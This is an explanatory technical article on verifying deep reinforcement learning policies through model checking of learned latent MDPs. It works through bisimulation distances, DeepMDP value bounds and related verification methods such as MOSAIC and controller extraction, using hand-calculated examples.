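# Verifying deep reinforcement learning policies by model checking a learned latent model

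## Deep policies, Markov decision processes and model checking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many numerical weights that training adjusts to increase the rewards. Applications range from playing games to controlling canals.

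Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property. In model checking, one such technique, an algorithm takes an explicit model of the system and computes whether the property holds, or with what probability, over every behaviour of that model. Neural policies rarely come with such a model because they often act in continuous environments with unknown dynamics. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) proposed learning one. Their method produces a small, finite model of the environment and a simplified copy of the policy that runs on it, which a model checker can process together. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) kept this approach but changed how the model is trained.

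### What testing leaves open

The usual way to judge a policy is to run it. For example, Delgrange and colleagues ran their policies for 30 episodes, each one run from start to finish, and averaged the return, which is the total reward collected in an episode. This is a reasonable measure of typical performance but a poor measure of rare failures. A policy that fails in one episode out of 100 has a 74% chance of getting through 30 independent episodes without a failure, since 0.99 to the power of 30 is about 0.74.

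Test episodes without failure give a statistical upper bound on the failure probability, but the bound is loose. Thirty such episodes rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 9.5%. Ruling out rates above one in a thousand takes roughly 3,000 episodes without failure. Each bound also covers only one event from one set of starting conditions, so the risk of another event, or the risk from a state halfway through an episode, needs a separate bound.

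Reinforcement learning theory provides a different kind of assurance. Some algorithms provably converge when the environment has finitely many states, and a few also do so in continuous environments. These proofs no longer apply once a general nonlinear function, such as a deep network, represents the policy or its value estimates. Even where the proofs apply, Delgrange and colleagues consider them insufficient for safety-critical uses because they describe the limit of training, while an operator has to judge the particular policy produced so far.

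### Markov decision processes and policies

The common language of reinforcement learning and probabilistic model checking is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has the following parts:

- a set S of states and a set A of actions, with at least one action available in every state
- a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s
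- a reward function R, where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s
- a set of atomic propositions, which are named facts such as "unsafe" or "goal", and a labelling function ℓ that assigns to each state the facts that are true in it
- an initial state.

The transition function is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Labels are less familiar in reinforcement learning than the other parts of the process. A reward can penalize a crash, but a low total reward may come from one crash or from many small inefficiencies. A label marks the crash itself, so a property can refer to it directly.

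A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the MDP turns into a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state by chance alone. Its transition probabilities are

P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

If states are continuous, P assigns probabilities to sets of next states instead of to individual states, and if actions are continuous, the sum over actions becomes an integral. In either case, the chain and its starting state determine the probability of every event defined over trajectories, which are infinite sequences of states and actions.

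### Properties and their discounted values

This line of work relies mostly on two kinds of event. Reachability, written ◇T, is the event that the system eventually enters a state with a label in the set T. Constrained reachability, written C U T and read "C until T", is the event that the system eventually enters T and stays inside C at every step before then. These events can also express safety properties. "Never fail" is the complement of reaching a failure state, and "get to the destination without failing" is constrained reachability with the destination as T and the absence of failure as C.

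An event of this kind has both a probability and a discounted value. Let τ be the time when the event first occurs, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discounted value is the expectation of γ^τ, where a trajectory on which the event never occurs counts as 0. Later occurrences therefore count for less. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the probability. For any smaller γ, it is less than or equal to the probability, so treating a discounted failure value as a failure probability will generally underestimate the risk.

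The discounted value is useful because it behaves like an ordinary reinforcement learning return. Suppose the system stays in T forever once it gets there, and each step in T gives a reward of 1 − γ while all other steps give 0. A trajectory that enters T at time τ then has a return of (1 − γ)(γ^τ + γ^(τ+1) + …), which equals γ^τ. For constrained reachability, the system also stays forever in any state that violates the constraint, where it receives no reward. Delgrange and colleagues use this construction to treat rewards and safety properties with the same mathematics. The drawback is that their error bounds contain the factor 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

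### A three-state chain, worked by hand

For example, a machine under a fixed policy might have the states "running", "failed" and "goal". From "running", it stays there with probability 0.90, fails with probability 0.02 and reaches the goal with probability 0.08. It never leaves "failed" or "goal".

Let x be the probability of eventual failure from "running". The machine either fails at the next step or stays in "running", where it faces the same risk again, so

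x = 0.02 + 0.90x, which gives x = 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2.

The same reasoning yields the discounted value v. Each step now costs a factor γ, and with γ = 0.99

v = 0.99 · (0.02 + 0.90v), which gives v = 0.0198 / 0.109 ≈ 0.18.

For one unknown, algebra is enough. A model with thousands of states leads to thousands of linked equations, and a standard way to solve them is value iteration. The algorithm stores one number per state. It sets the number for target states to 1 and all others to 0. In every round it then replaces the number of each undecided state by γ times the average of its successors' numbers, weighted by the transition probabilities. States that violate the constraint keep the value 0. In the example the update for "running" is

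new v = 0.0198 + 0.891 · old v.

| Rounds | Value with γ = 0.99 | Value with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0198 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | 0.0374 | 0.0380 |
| 3 | 0.0532 | 0.0542 |
| 10 | 0.1244 | 0.1303 |
| 20 | 0.1636 | 0.1757 |
| 50 | 0.1811 | 0.1990 |
| Limit | 0.1817 | 0.2000 |

After k rounds, the right-hand column contains the probability of failing within k steps. With γ = 0.99, each round multiplies the remaining error by 0.891, so the number of rounds needed for a given precision is predictable. Value iteration also works when no policy is fixed. The update then takes the maximum over the available actions, and for a failure property, the result is the highest risk of failure under any policy.

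The gap between 0.18 and 0.2 is small because the machine fails or reaches the goal after only ten steps on average. Suppose a slower machine stays in "running" with probability 0.990, fails with probability 0.002 and reaches the goal with probability 0.008. Its failure probability is still 0.2, but its discounted value is 0.00198 / 0.0199, or about 0.10, which is little more than half the first machine's.

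### Long-run behaviour and restarts

Reinforcement learning environments usually restart when an episode ends. The example can include this by sending the machine from "failed" or "goal" back to "running" at the next step. The chain now runs forever, and the share of time that it spends in each state settles down to fixed proportions. These proportions form the stationary distribution, written ξ_π. It satisfies the balance condition

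ξ_π(s′) = Σ_s ξ_π(s) · P_π(s′ | s),

meaning that one more step of the chain leaves the proportions unchanged. For the restarting machine the solution is about 90.9% of the time in "running", 1.8% in "failed" and 7.3% in "goal".

A system is ergodic if, under any given policy, it settles into the same stationary distribution from every starting state. Delgrange and colleagues assume that the environment is ergodic, and cite a published result that every episodic reinforcement learning process is. They need this assumption because they measure the quality of a learned model as an average over the policy's stationary distribution, ξ_π. This average weights states by how often the policy visits them, so rarely visited states barely affect it.

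Restarts also change which property is worth checking. The restarting machine eventually fails with probability 1 because it gets endlessly many attempts, so plain reachability is useless as a measure of risk. The informative property is "no goal until failure", which covers only a single attempt and still has probability 0.2. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* checks a property of this kind for CartPole, a standard test problem in which a cart must balance a pole. The property, ¬Reset U Unsafe, means that the system enters an unsafe state before the episode resets.

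### Why a neural policy is not an input for a model checker

Delgrange and colleagues name PRISM, Modest and Storm as tools that could check their models. All three can analyse discrete MDPs. As the calculation above shows, value iteration stores a number for every state, so the model must have finitely many states. It also averages over successors, so it needs a numerical value for every transition probability. A model with 512 states meets both requirements easily, since a fixed policy leaves at most 512 × 512 = 262,144 transition probabilities.

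A neural policy in CartPole meets neither requirement. The state consists of four real numbers (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and the velocity of its tip), so there are infinitely many states. The formula for the induced chain multiplies π(a | s), which the network supplies for any state, by P(s′ | s, a), which belongs to the environment. An agent that does not know the dynamics can only sample from them, one next state at a time, and in a continuous space it will almost never return to exactly the same state to sample again. Counting how often each transition occurs therefore requires grouping states together first.

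A regular grid, the obvious way to group states, scales badly. With 100 intervals per variable, CartPole needs 100 million cells, and LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing with eight state variables, needs 10^16. A grid also ignores behaviour, so it can group states that have quite different futures and put interchangeable states in distant cells. Delgrange and colleagues instead let a neural network learn the grouping. They chose codes of 9 bits for CartPole and 16 bits for LunarLander, which allow 512 and 65,536 states, to keep the models small enough for model checkers to handle.

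### The method in four steps

VUB AI Lab, the Brussels laboratory where Delgrange and Nowé worked, describes the idea as learning a simple, human-understandable model by observing the agent's interaction with its environment. In outline, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm. For CartPole, Delgrange and colleagues used DQN, which trains a network to predict the long-term reward of each action. For problems with continuous actions they used SAC, which trains a randomised policy directly.
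2. Run this policy in the environment and use the recorded states, actions, rewards and labels to learn a latent model. This is a small discrete MDP with two embedding functions that connect it to the original: φ sends each real state to a latent state, and ψ turns a latent action into a real one. The same training process distils the policy, which means that it fits a simpler policy on the latent states to imitate the original network.
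3. Give the latent model and the distilled policy to a model checker. Together they form a finite Markov chain, and the checker computes the value of each property as in the three-state example.
4. Run the distilled policy in the real environment, measure how far the latent model's predictions deviate from what happens, and derive a bound on the difference between the computed values and the real ones.

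The guarantee covers the distilled policy, not the network from the first step. An operator who wants to rely on the guarantee must deploy the distilled policy along with φ and ψ. The distilled policy is useful only if it performs about as well as the original network, which serves as its teacher. Delgrange and colleagues therefore compared the returns of the two in the real environment and found that the distilled policies eventually matched the originals.

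The third and fourth steps also differ in certainty. The checker calculates its result for the latent chain, and this result is correct up to numerical precision. The connection to the real environment is based on samples, as in testing, and holds with a chosen level of confidence. The additional machinery provides broad coverage, because one learned model gives values for every property that its labels can express, from every latent state, and one set of measurements supports the bounds for all of these properties. The bounds apply to averages over the states that the distilled policy visits, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound for each state separately.

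### One CartPole state, from sensor to action

Suppose that the cart is at position 0.30 and moving slowly to the left, while the pole leans by 0.04 radians. In the 2021 experiments CartPole has two labels. One holds if the position is below 1.5 and the other if the angle is below 0.15 radians, so this state has both: safe position and safe angle. (The 2023 paper labels the unsafe side instead.)

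The embedding function φ converts the four real numbers into 9 bits, for example 110100110. Two of the bits, the leading 11 in this example, are copied directly from the labels. A trained network produces the other seven, which can distinguish up to 128 situations for each combination of labels. Copying the labels ensures that a real state and its code always have the same labels, so "unsafe" has the same meaning in the latent model as in the environment.

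The distilled policy receives only the code, so it must use the same action probabilities for every real state with the code 110100110, for example 0.9 for pushing right and 0.1 for pushing left. The policy samples a latent action from these probabilities, and the function ψ turns it into a real action. CartPole has only two actions, so the latent model uses the same two and ψ changes nothing. In Pendulum, where the agent applies a continuous turning force to a swinging rod, the latent model has three actions, and ψ computes the force from the latent action and the current real state.

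The environment executes the push and moves to a new real state, which φ encodes. The latent model separately predicts the next code from the current code, 110100110, and the action "right". It assigns a probability to each of the 512 codes, perhaps 0.7 to the same code and 0.3 split among a few others. This randomness can appear even where the real system is deterministic, because a single code covers many real states, only some of which will change code at the next step.

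If the new real state again has the code 110100110, an outcome to which the model gave a probability of 0.7, the transition adds 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 to the estimated transition error. An outcome with a probability of 0 in the model would add 1. The fourth step of the method uses the average of these contributions over many transitions. The latent model would be exact only if real states with the same code had the same labels, the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group of equivalent states, a condition known as bisimulation.

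## Measuring how alike two stochastic systems are, from bisimulation to DeepMDP

Bisimulation comes from concurrency theory, the study of interacting processes. Park and Milner developed it around 1980 for processes without probabilities, and Larsen and Skou (1989) extended it to processes with random transitions in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*. In *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence*, Deng and Feng credit Larsen and Skou with first describing this equivalence through tests, which are experiments an observer can run on a process.

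For an MDP, an equivalence relation on the states is a bisimulation if any two equivalent states s and t meet three conditions for every action a:

- ℓ(s) = ℓ(t), so the same labels hold in both
- R(s, a) = R(t, a)
- P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every equivalence class C, where P(C | s, a) is the total probability of moving from s into C.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. A Markov chain has no actions to compare, and its bisimilar states have the same probability for every event defined by labels. A model checker can therefore merge bisimilar states without changing any result.

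The third condition refers to the classes being defined, but an algorithm can find them by refinement. It starts by grouping states that have the same labels and rewards, then splits a group whenever two of its members have different probabilities of moving into some other group. When no group needs splitting, the groups are the bisimulation classes. This takes on the order of |A| · |S|³ operations, according to *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012), a 2004 conference paper that went online in 2012.

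### A change of 0.01

Machine A from the earlier example stays in "running" with probability 0.90, fails with probability 0.02 and reaches the goal with probability 0.08. An exact copy, machine B, is bisimilar to it. Bisimilarity depends only on the total probability of moving into each class, so B would still be bisimilar to A if it alternated between two running states, one for the day and one for the night, as long as both states led to "failed" with probability 0.02 and to "goal" with probability 0.08.

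If 0.01 of probability in machine B moves from "goal" to "failed", B fails with probability 0.03 and reaches the goal with probability 0.07. The two running states are then no longer bisimilar. Refinement separates them in its first pass, just as it would separate A from a machine that fails at every step.

Ferns and colleagues object that bisimulation requires exact agreement between numbers that usually come from experiments or estimates. The objection applies fully to a learned latent model, because a neural network will almost never reproduce the environment's probabilities exactly. Still, the difference between A and B is not negligible. The extra risk of 0.01 recurs at every step in "running", which raises the probability of eventual failure from 0.2 for A to 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3 for B. A useful measure of similarity has to reflect such accumulated effects without classing all systems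 that differ as completely different.

Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues (1999) proposed distances for this purpose in *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems*, and the same four researchers published a journal article, *Metrics for labelled Markov processes* (Jagadeesan, Desharnais and colleagues, 2004). Van Breugel and Worrell (2001) also objected, as the starting point of *Towards Quantitative Verification of Probabilistic Transition Systems*, that yes-or-no equivalences fit poorly with quantitative data. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup then extended the idea to MDPs, where rewards matter as well. All of these distances are pseudometrics, which means that they are symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, but two different states may be at distance 0. For a bisimulation distance, this happens exactly when the states are bisimilar.

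### Wasserstein distance and total variation

To compare two states, one has to compare the probability distributions over their successors. The Wasserstein distance, which Ferns and colleagues call the Kantorovich metric, treats a distribution as a pile of sand and asks how much it costs to reshape one pile into another. If d(x, y) is the cost of moving one unit from x to y, then

W_d(P, Q) = min over λ of Σ_x,y λ(x, y) · d(x, y),

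where λ(x, y) is the amount moved from x to y. A valid plan λ removes exactly P(x) from each x and delivers exactly Q(y) to each y.

For machines A and B, suppose for now that the two running states are at distance 0 and that states with different labels are at distance 1. The optimal plan moves a probability of only 0.01, from "goal" to "failed", so its total of probability times distance is 0.01.

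The same distance has a second formula, known as the dual form:

W_d(P, Q) = max over f of | E_P[f] − E_Q[f] |,

where f ranges over the 1-Lipschitz functions, those with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y. (For continuous distributions, sums become integrals, and the minimum and maximum become an infimum and a supremum.) In the example, let f be 1 on "failed" and 0 elsewhere. Its expectation is 0.02 for A and 0.03 for B, a difference of 0.01. Any transport plan gives an upper bound on the distance and any admissible f gives a lower bound, so the plan and the function together prove that 0.01 is exact.

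Total variation is the special case in which any two distinct points are at distance 1. It can be written as

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|,

and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. If the running states of A and B count as one state, the total variation between their successor distributions is 0.01. If they count as two, it is ½(0.90 + 0.90 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.91, although the machines behave almost identically. In a continuous space this problem is severe, since two distributions concentrated on single points have total variation 1 unless the points coincide.

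Total variation is more reasonable for a latent model with finitely many codes, and it is easy to calculate. The error of 0.3 in the CartPole example was a total variation. It is 1 − 0.7, the distance between a distribution with all its mass on the observed code and one that gives that code probability 0.7.

### The bisimulation distance as a fixed point

The Wasserstein distance needs a cost d between states, and the natural cost is the bisimulation distance itself. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the distance is the solution of the following equation. If the labels of s and t differ, d(s, t) = 1. Otherwise

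d(s, t) = max over a of [ (1 − γ) · |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ].

Two states are therefore close if their rewards are close and their successors are close, with later differences counting for less. The unknown d appears on both sides, as in the equation for the failure probability, and iteration solves this equation too. We start with any bounded guess for d, insert it on the right, and repeat with the result.

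In *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, the 2005 sequel to their paper on finite MDPs, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) proved that each round of such an iteration multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the equation therefore has exactly one solution, and the iteration converges to it from any initial guess.

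For machines A and B with γ = 0.99, start with distance 0 between states with the same labels and 1 between all others. No rewards are involved, so the first round gives

d₁ = 0.99 · 0.01 = 0.0099.

In the second round, moving probability from A's running state to B's costs 0.0099 per unit instead of nothing, and 0.90 of the probability makes this move. Hence

d₂ = 0.99 · (0.01 + 0.90 · 0.0099) ≈ 0.0187.

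The limit satisfies d = 0.99 · (0.01 + 0.90d), so d = 0.0099 / 0.109 ≈ 0.0908. This is about nine times the one-step difference of 0.01 because that difference accumulates over repeated steps.

### Why closeness bounds the difference in value

Value iteration and the distance iteration run in parallel:

| Rounds | Failure value of A | Failure value of B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0198 | 0.0297 | 0.0099 |
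| 2 | 0.0374 | 0.0562 | 0.0187 |
| 3 | 0.0532 | 0.0797 | 0.0266 |
| 10 | 0.1244 | 0.1866 | 0.0622 |
| Limit | 0.1817 | 0.2725 | 0.0908 |

In every row, the difference in values equals the distance, up to rounding. In general the difference is at most the distance, which follows from the dual form. Suppose that after some round the values of any two states differ by no more than the current distance between them. The value function is then one of the 1-Lipschitz functions f in the dual form, so its expectations under two successor distributions differ by at most the Wasserstein distance. Multiplying by γ gives the next round of both iterations, and the inequality still holds, so it also holds in the limit.

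The same argument applies to events other than failure. In a Markov chain, the discounted value of any reachability or constrained reachability property over the labels differs between states s and t by at most d(s, t). For ordinary returns with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is d(s, t) / (1 − γ), because these returns can be as large as 1 / (1 − γ). Ferns and colleagues proved the corresponding bound for the values of optimal policies in an MDP.

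With γ = 1, the distance between A and B is 0.1, which equals the gap between their failure probabilities. An operator usually wants probabilities, but the uniqueness proof fails when γ = 1. For two states that each transition only to themselves, the equation reduces to d = d, which every number satisfies, so the distance has to be defined as the smallest solution. Van Breugel, Sharma and Worrell studied how to calculate the distance without discounting in *Approximating a Behavioural Pseudometric without Discount for Probabilistic Systems*. Research on the undiscounted case continues, for example in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026).

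### The cost of computing the distance

Each round of the iteration requires solving an optimal transport problem for every action and every pair of states. Ferns and colleagues estimated that a round takes on the order of |A| · |S|⁴ · log |S| operations, and reaching a precision of 0.01 with γ = 0.99 takes 459 rounds. For the 65,536 codes of the LunarLander model, |S|⁴ alone is about 1.8 × 10^19.

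They also tried a distance that uses total variation over the bisimulation classes. On a grid world with 25 cells, they merged states that lay within a tolerance ε of each other. In their experiments, the total variation distance was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute than the distance that solves the full transport problem. At high discount factors, however, it jumped from merging no states to merging all of them as ε increased, while the transport distance allowed intermediate groupings.

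The paper on infinite state spaces established the distance for continuous environments whose rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the state. In one example simple enough to solve by hand, the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the distance between x and y is |x − y| / (1 − γ). Ferns and colleagues described the methods they had investigated for computing the distance in the general case as unsatisfactory. All of these methods also assume known transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learning agent lacks.

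### DeepMDP: two losses in place of a distance

*DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) showed how to benefit from the bisimulation distance without computing it. The paper is about representation learning, not verification. An Atari game image has 33,600 pixel values, but the positions and velocities of three objects are enough to play Pong. The researchers wanted a neural network to find such a compact description, with a guarantee that it preserves what matters for the task.

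A DeepMDP is a latent model with a continuous state space, the same actions as the environment and an embedding function φ. Bars mark the parts of the latent model, so R̄ is its reward function and P̄ its transition function. For each state and action, two losses measure its errors:

L_R(s, a) = |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P(s, a) = W(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a)).

Here φP(· | s, a) is the distribution of the next code when the real environment produces the next state and φ encodes it. The transition loss compares this distribution with the latent model's prediction.

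The global losses are the largest values of L_R and L_P over all states and actions. The local losses are the average values under some distribution ξ of states and actions, typically the policy's stationary distribution. The two can differ greatly. If the transition loss is 0.5 in states that the policy visits once in 1,000 steps and 0.001 everywhere else, the global loss is 0.5 and the local loss is about 0.0015. Only the local losses are practical to train on, because an agent can average over states it has visited but cannot search a continuous space for the worst one.

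### What small losses guarantee

The value bounds require the latent value function to be smooth. Let K_V be its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a difference in value and the distance between the two latent states. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For global losses, the bound that Gelada and colleagues proved holds in every state and for every action:

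|Q(s, a) − Q̄(φ(s), a)| ≤ (L_R + γ · K_V · L_P) / (1 − γ).

For local losses under the policy's stationary distribution, the right-hand side has the same form but bounds only the average of the left-hand side over that distribution.

The proof bounds the value error Δ by splitting one step into three parts. The reward error contributes at most L_R. By the dual form, the error in the successor distribution contributes at most γ · K_V · L_P. The value error at the next state contributes at most γΔ. Therefore Δ ≤ L_R + γ · K_V · L_P + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the bound. In the local case, Δ is an average over the stationary distribution, which does not change after a step of the policy, so the average error at the next state is also Δ.

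Machines A and B show how loose the bound can be. If B is treated as a latent model of A and distinct latent states are at distance 1, there is no reward error, the largest transition error is 0.01 and K_V is 1. With γ = 0.99, the bound is therefore 0.99 · 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.99, which is almost uninformative for values between 0 and 1. The failure values actually differ by 0.09. The bound is so much larger because the factor 1 / (1 − γ) allows for an error at every step forever, while these machines stay in "running" for only ten steps on average.

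Gelada and colleagues also bounded how far the values of two real states can differ when φ gives them similar codes. If the global losses are zero, φ never gives the same code to states with different values. The local version divides the error by the probability that the policy visits each of the two states, so the error term is 1,000 times larger for a state visited once in 1,000 steps. In a continuous environment, where a single state usually has probability 0, the bound gives no guarantee.

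A further theorem connects the model to bisimulation. Let K_R and K_P be the Lipschitz constants of the latent rewards and transitions, and let d̄ be the distance between codes. Then

d(s, t) ≤ (1 − γ)K_R / (1 − γK_P) · d̄(φ(s), φ(t)) + 2 · (L_R + γ · L_P · K_R / (1 − γK_P)),

where both losses are global. If they are zero, real states with the same code are bisimilar. The theorem needs γK_P < 1, an assumption that Gelada and colleagues themselves call relatively strong. With γ = 0.99, nearby latent states may move apart by a factor of at most about 1.01 per step, which is a demanding condition for a system like a falling pole, where small differences grow quickly.

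### DonutWorld and Atari

The first experiments used DonutWorld, a small artificial environment in which an agent earns rewards for running clockwise around a track. The agent receives 32 × 32 greyscale images, but its two coordinates fully describe the state. A DeepMDP with a two-dimensional latent space recovered these coordinates well. A standard autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, arranged its latent space less meaningfully even when it reconstructed the images almost perfectly. In a version with four identical tracks, the DeepMDP gave almost the same code to corresponding positions on different tracks, which bisimulation treats as equivalent.

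If φ maps every state to the same code, the next code is trivial to predict and the transition loss is zero. Gradient descent tended to reach this useless solution early in training, and the reward loss was needed to move it away. This happened within a few thousand iterations in DonutWorld, but Gelada and colleagues report that it is often much harder in complex environments such as Atari.

They then added the two losses when training C51, an established reinforcement learning agent, on 60 Atari games with three runs per game. Scores improved on most games. Predicting the next latent state also worked better than reconstructing the current image, predicting the next image, or predicting the next outputs of the agent's value network. The gains depended heavily on the architecture of the transition network. These results support DeepMDP as an aid to learning, and later work on latent models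 used it as a baseline. However, a higher game score is not evidence that the model's predicted values are accurate enough to certify a policy.

### Obstacles to verification

The latent space of a DeepMDP is continuous, so a model checker cannot process the learned model, just as it cannot process the original environment. DeepMDPs also have no labels, so properties such as "never enter an unsafe state" have no direct counterpart in the model.

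Minimizing a Wasserstein distance from samples takes a lot of computation and can give biased gradients, so Gelada and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the environment and the latent model were both deterministic. Each distribution is then a single point, and the transition loss becomes the distance between the predicted code and the observed one. This is convenient for representation learning, but a deterministic model under a deterministic policy assigns every event a probability of 0 or 1. They also discuss an alternative, training a second network to find the maximizing function in the dual form, which became the basis of *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*.

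The bisimulation theorem covers only the global losses, which nobody can measure in an unknown continuous environment. Gelada and colleagues speculated that a local version should exist but noted that it would require a new, local bisimulation distance. Delgrange and colleagues later proved local bounds.

Even the local value bound does not give an operator a reliable number, because DeepMDP provides no procedure for estimating L_P or K_V to within a stated error at a stated confidence level. In a random environment, calculating L_P at a given state requires the whole distribution of next codes, but a run of the environment supplies only one sample from it. The constant K_V depends on the smoothness of neural networks, which the experiments encouraged with a training penalty but did not certify.

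## Verifying neural policies when a model of the environment is given

A learned model is necessary only where nobody can write down an exact one. The dynamics of games, simulators and well-understood machines are available as equations or program code, and by 2020 several research groups had used such models to verify neural policies. The network itself was still an obstacle, and their methods either bound its outputs, replace it with a simpler policy, or query it state by state.

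### Bounding the network and the dynamics together

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented MOSAIC, an algorithm for verifying policies that act in a continuous state space. The user supplies the policy network, a fault model, and a function that gives the next state for every state and action. This function must be deterministic, so all randomness comes from the fault model, which gives the probability that an action goes wrong. In the experiments, every action had a 0.2 probability of taking effect twice. The user also specifies the initial states, the failure states and a number of steps k.

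MOSAIC covers the initial states with boxes, each of which gives a range for every state variable. It then expands each box in three stages:

1. It splits the box into pieces until the network picks the same action everywhere in a piece. To confirm this, it calculates bounds on the network's outputs over the whole piece.
2. For each outcome of the fault model, it calculates a new box that contains every possible successor of the piece. This uses interval arithmetic, which applies the equations to ranges instead of single numbers.
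3. It marks a new box as a failure if any state in it is a failure state. Otherwise it expands the new box in turn, up to k steps.

The result is a finite MDP whose states are the boxes. The choices in each box are that box's pieces, and the probabilities come from the fault model. The model checker PRISM computes the highest probability of reaching a failure box within k steps. Bacci and Parker proved that this probability is never below the true failure probability of any state in the initial box.

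For example, suppose a cart moves along a line in steps of length 1 and fails beyond position 3.8. The policy moves right from positions below 2 and left from all others, and the initial box runs from 1.6 to 2.4. From positions between 1.6 and 2, a normal step ends safely between 2.6 and 3, but a doubled step ends between 3.6 and 4. That range contains failure states, so the one-step bound for the whole initial box is 0.2, the probability of a doubled step. This is too high for a cart that starts at 1.7, since a doubled step would take it only to 3.7. MOSAIC can refine its answer by splitting boxes with high bounds. Here, splits at 1.8 and 2 would leave the bound of 0.2 only between those two positions, where it is correct.

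Bacci and Parker tested networks with three layers of 64 units on versions of Pendulum and CartPole, up to a horizon of 7 steps. The CartPole abstraction had up to about 75,000 states and took roughly 30 minutes. The Pendulum abstraction grew to about 225,000 states after 50 refinement steps. For part of the Pendulum's initial region, the bound was exactly zero. Test episodes could not establish this, because the result covers infinitely many starting states. However, a 7-step horizon is short compared with the policies' training episodes, which ran for up to 1,000 steps.

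### Random policies and unlimited time

MOSAIC assumes that the policy always takes the same action in the same state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) removes this restriction. A probabilistic policy can have different action probabilities at different points of a box, so the paper uses an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. The solver assumes the worst values in these ranges at every step.

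If one box contained some states that behave like machine A from the earlier example and others that behave like machine B, the probability of its failure transition would range from 0.02 to 0.03. The bound after ten steps would be machine B's failure probability, 0.195, even for a starting state that behaves like A and has a true failure probability of 0.130. Wide ranges make the bound useless, so the method samples the policy and splits regions where the action probabilities vary. It also replaces boxes with polyhedra, which can fit the reachable states more closely. The method still gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps, and it again requires known dynamics.

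According to Gross and Spieker (2024) in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker presented the first technique for verifying neural policies over unlimited time in 2021. The technique encloses all reachable states in polyhedra and checks that they stay inside a safe region. It gives a yes-or-no answer without probabilities. It also encodes the network as an optimization problem, which becomes harder to solve as the network grows.

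### Recurrent policies as finite controllers

An agent that observes only part of the state often needs memory. A recurrent neural network stores this memory as a vector of real numbers, so even in a finite environment there is no finite Markov chain to check. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) solves this by rounding the memory. The method requires a recurrent policy, a property and a complete partially observable MDP (POMDP), which is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state.

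They insert a small autoencoder into the network to turn its memory into B numbers, each −1, 0 or 1. The memory can then take at most 3^B values, or 27 if B is 3. They run the modified network in the model and record how the memory changes after each action and observation. The records define a finite-state controller, a table that gives the action probabilities and the next memory value. Together, the controller and the POMDP form a finite Markov chain for PRISM to check.

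If the property fails, the method examines the controller's decisions in critical states. Near-uniform action probabilities suggest that the network was trained on too little data, so the method generates more. Otherwise, it allows more memory values. In one example, three states produce the same observation, and the agent must reach a target with a probability of at least 0.9. A controller without useful memory that always moves up succeeds with probability 1/3. Because its choice is deterministic, the method adds a second memory value. A controller that alternates between up and down then meets the requirement.

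In the largest experiment, the agent had to reach a target among obstacles in a model with 160,000 states. The extracted controller used nine memory values and succeeded with probability 0.98, and the computation took 8,173 seconds. PRISM's own POMDP solver ran out of memory on a version with 625 states. Carr and colleagues state that their results are within 2% of optimal, but on a 5 × 5 grid the expected cost was 5.91, 9% higher than the 5.42 achieved by a near-optimal solver.

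The probability of 0.98 is exact for the extracted controller in the given POMDP, but it does not apply to the original network, whose memory the controller only approximates. The autoencoder in this method compresses the policy's memory, whereas the one Delgrange and colleagues introduced a year later compresses the states of the environment. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) restates the method's loop of extraction, verification and refinement.

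### Decision trees in place of the network

A decision tree chooses an action through a short sequence of comparisons, which makes it much easier to analyse than a network. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained trees to imitate neural policies. They proved that one tree never loses a toy game based on Pong and that another keeps a cart-pole system stable. The trees performed as well as the original networks and could replace them.

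Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, also used trees to look for errors in a network that remains in use. In their case study, a taxi collects three passengers on a 10 × 10 grid, which gives about 10^8 states. They recorded 1,000 episodes of the trained network and fitted several tree-based models to its choices. A forest of five trees collected an average of 154 passengers in 1,000 steps, compared with 159 for the network.

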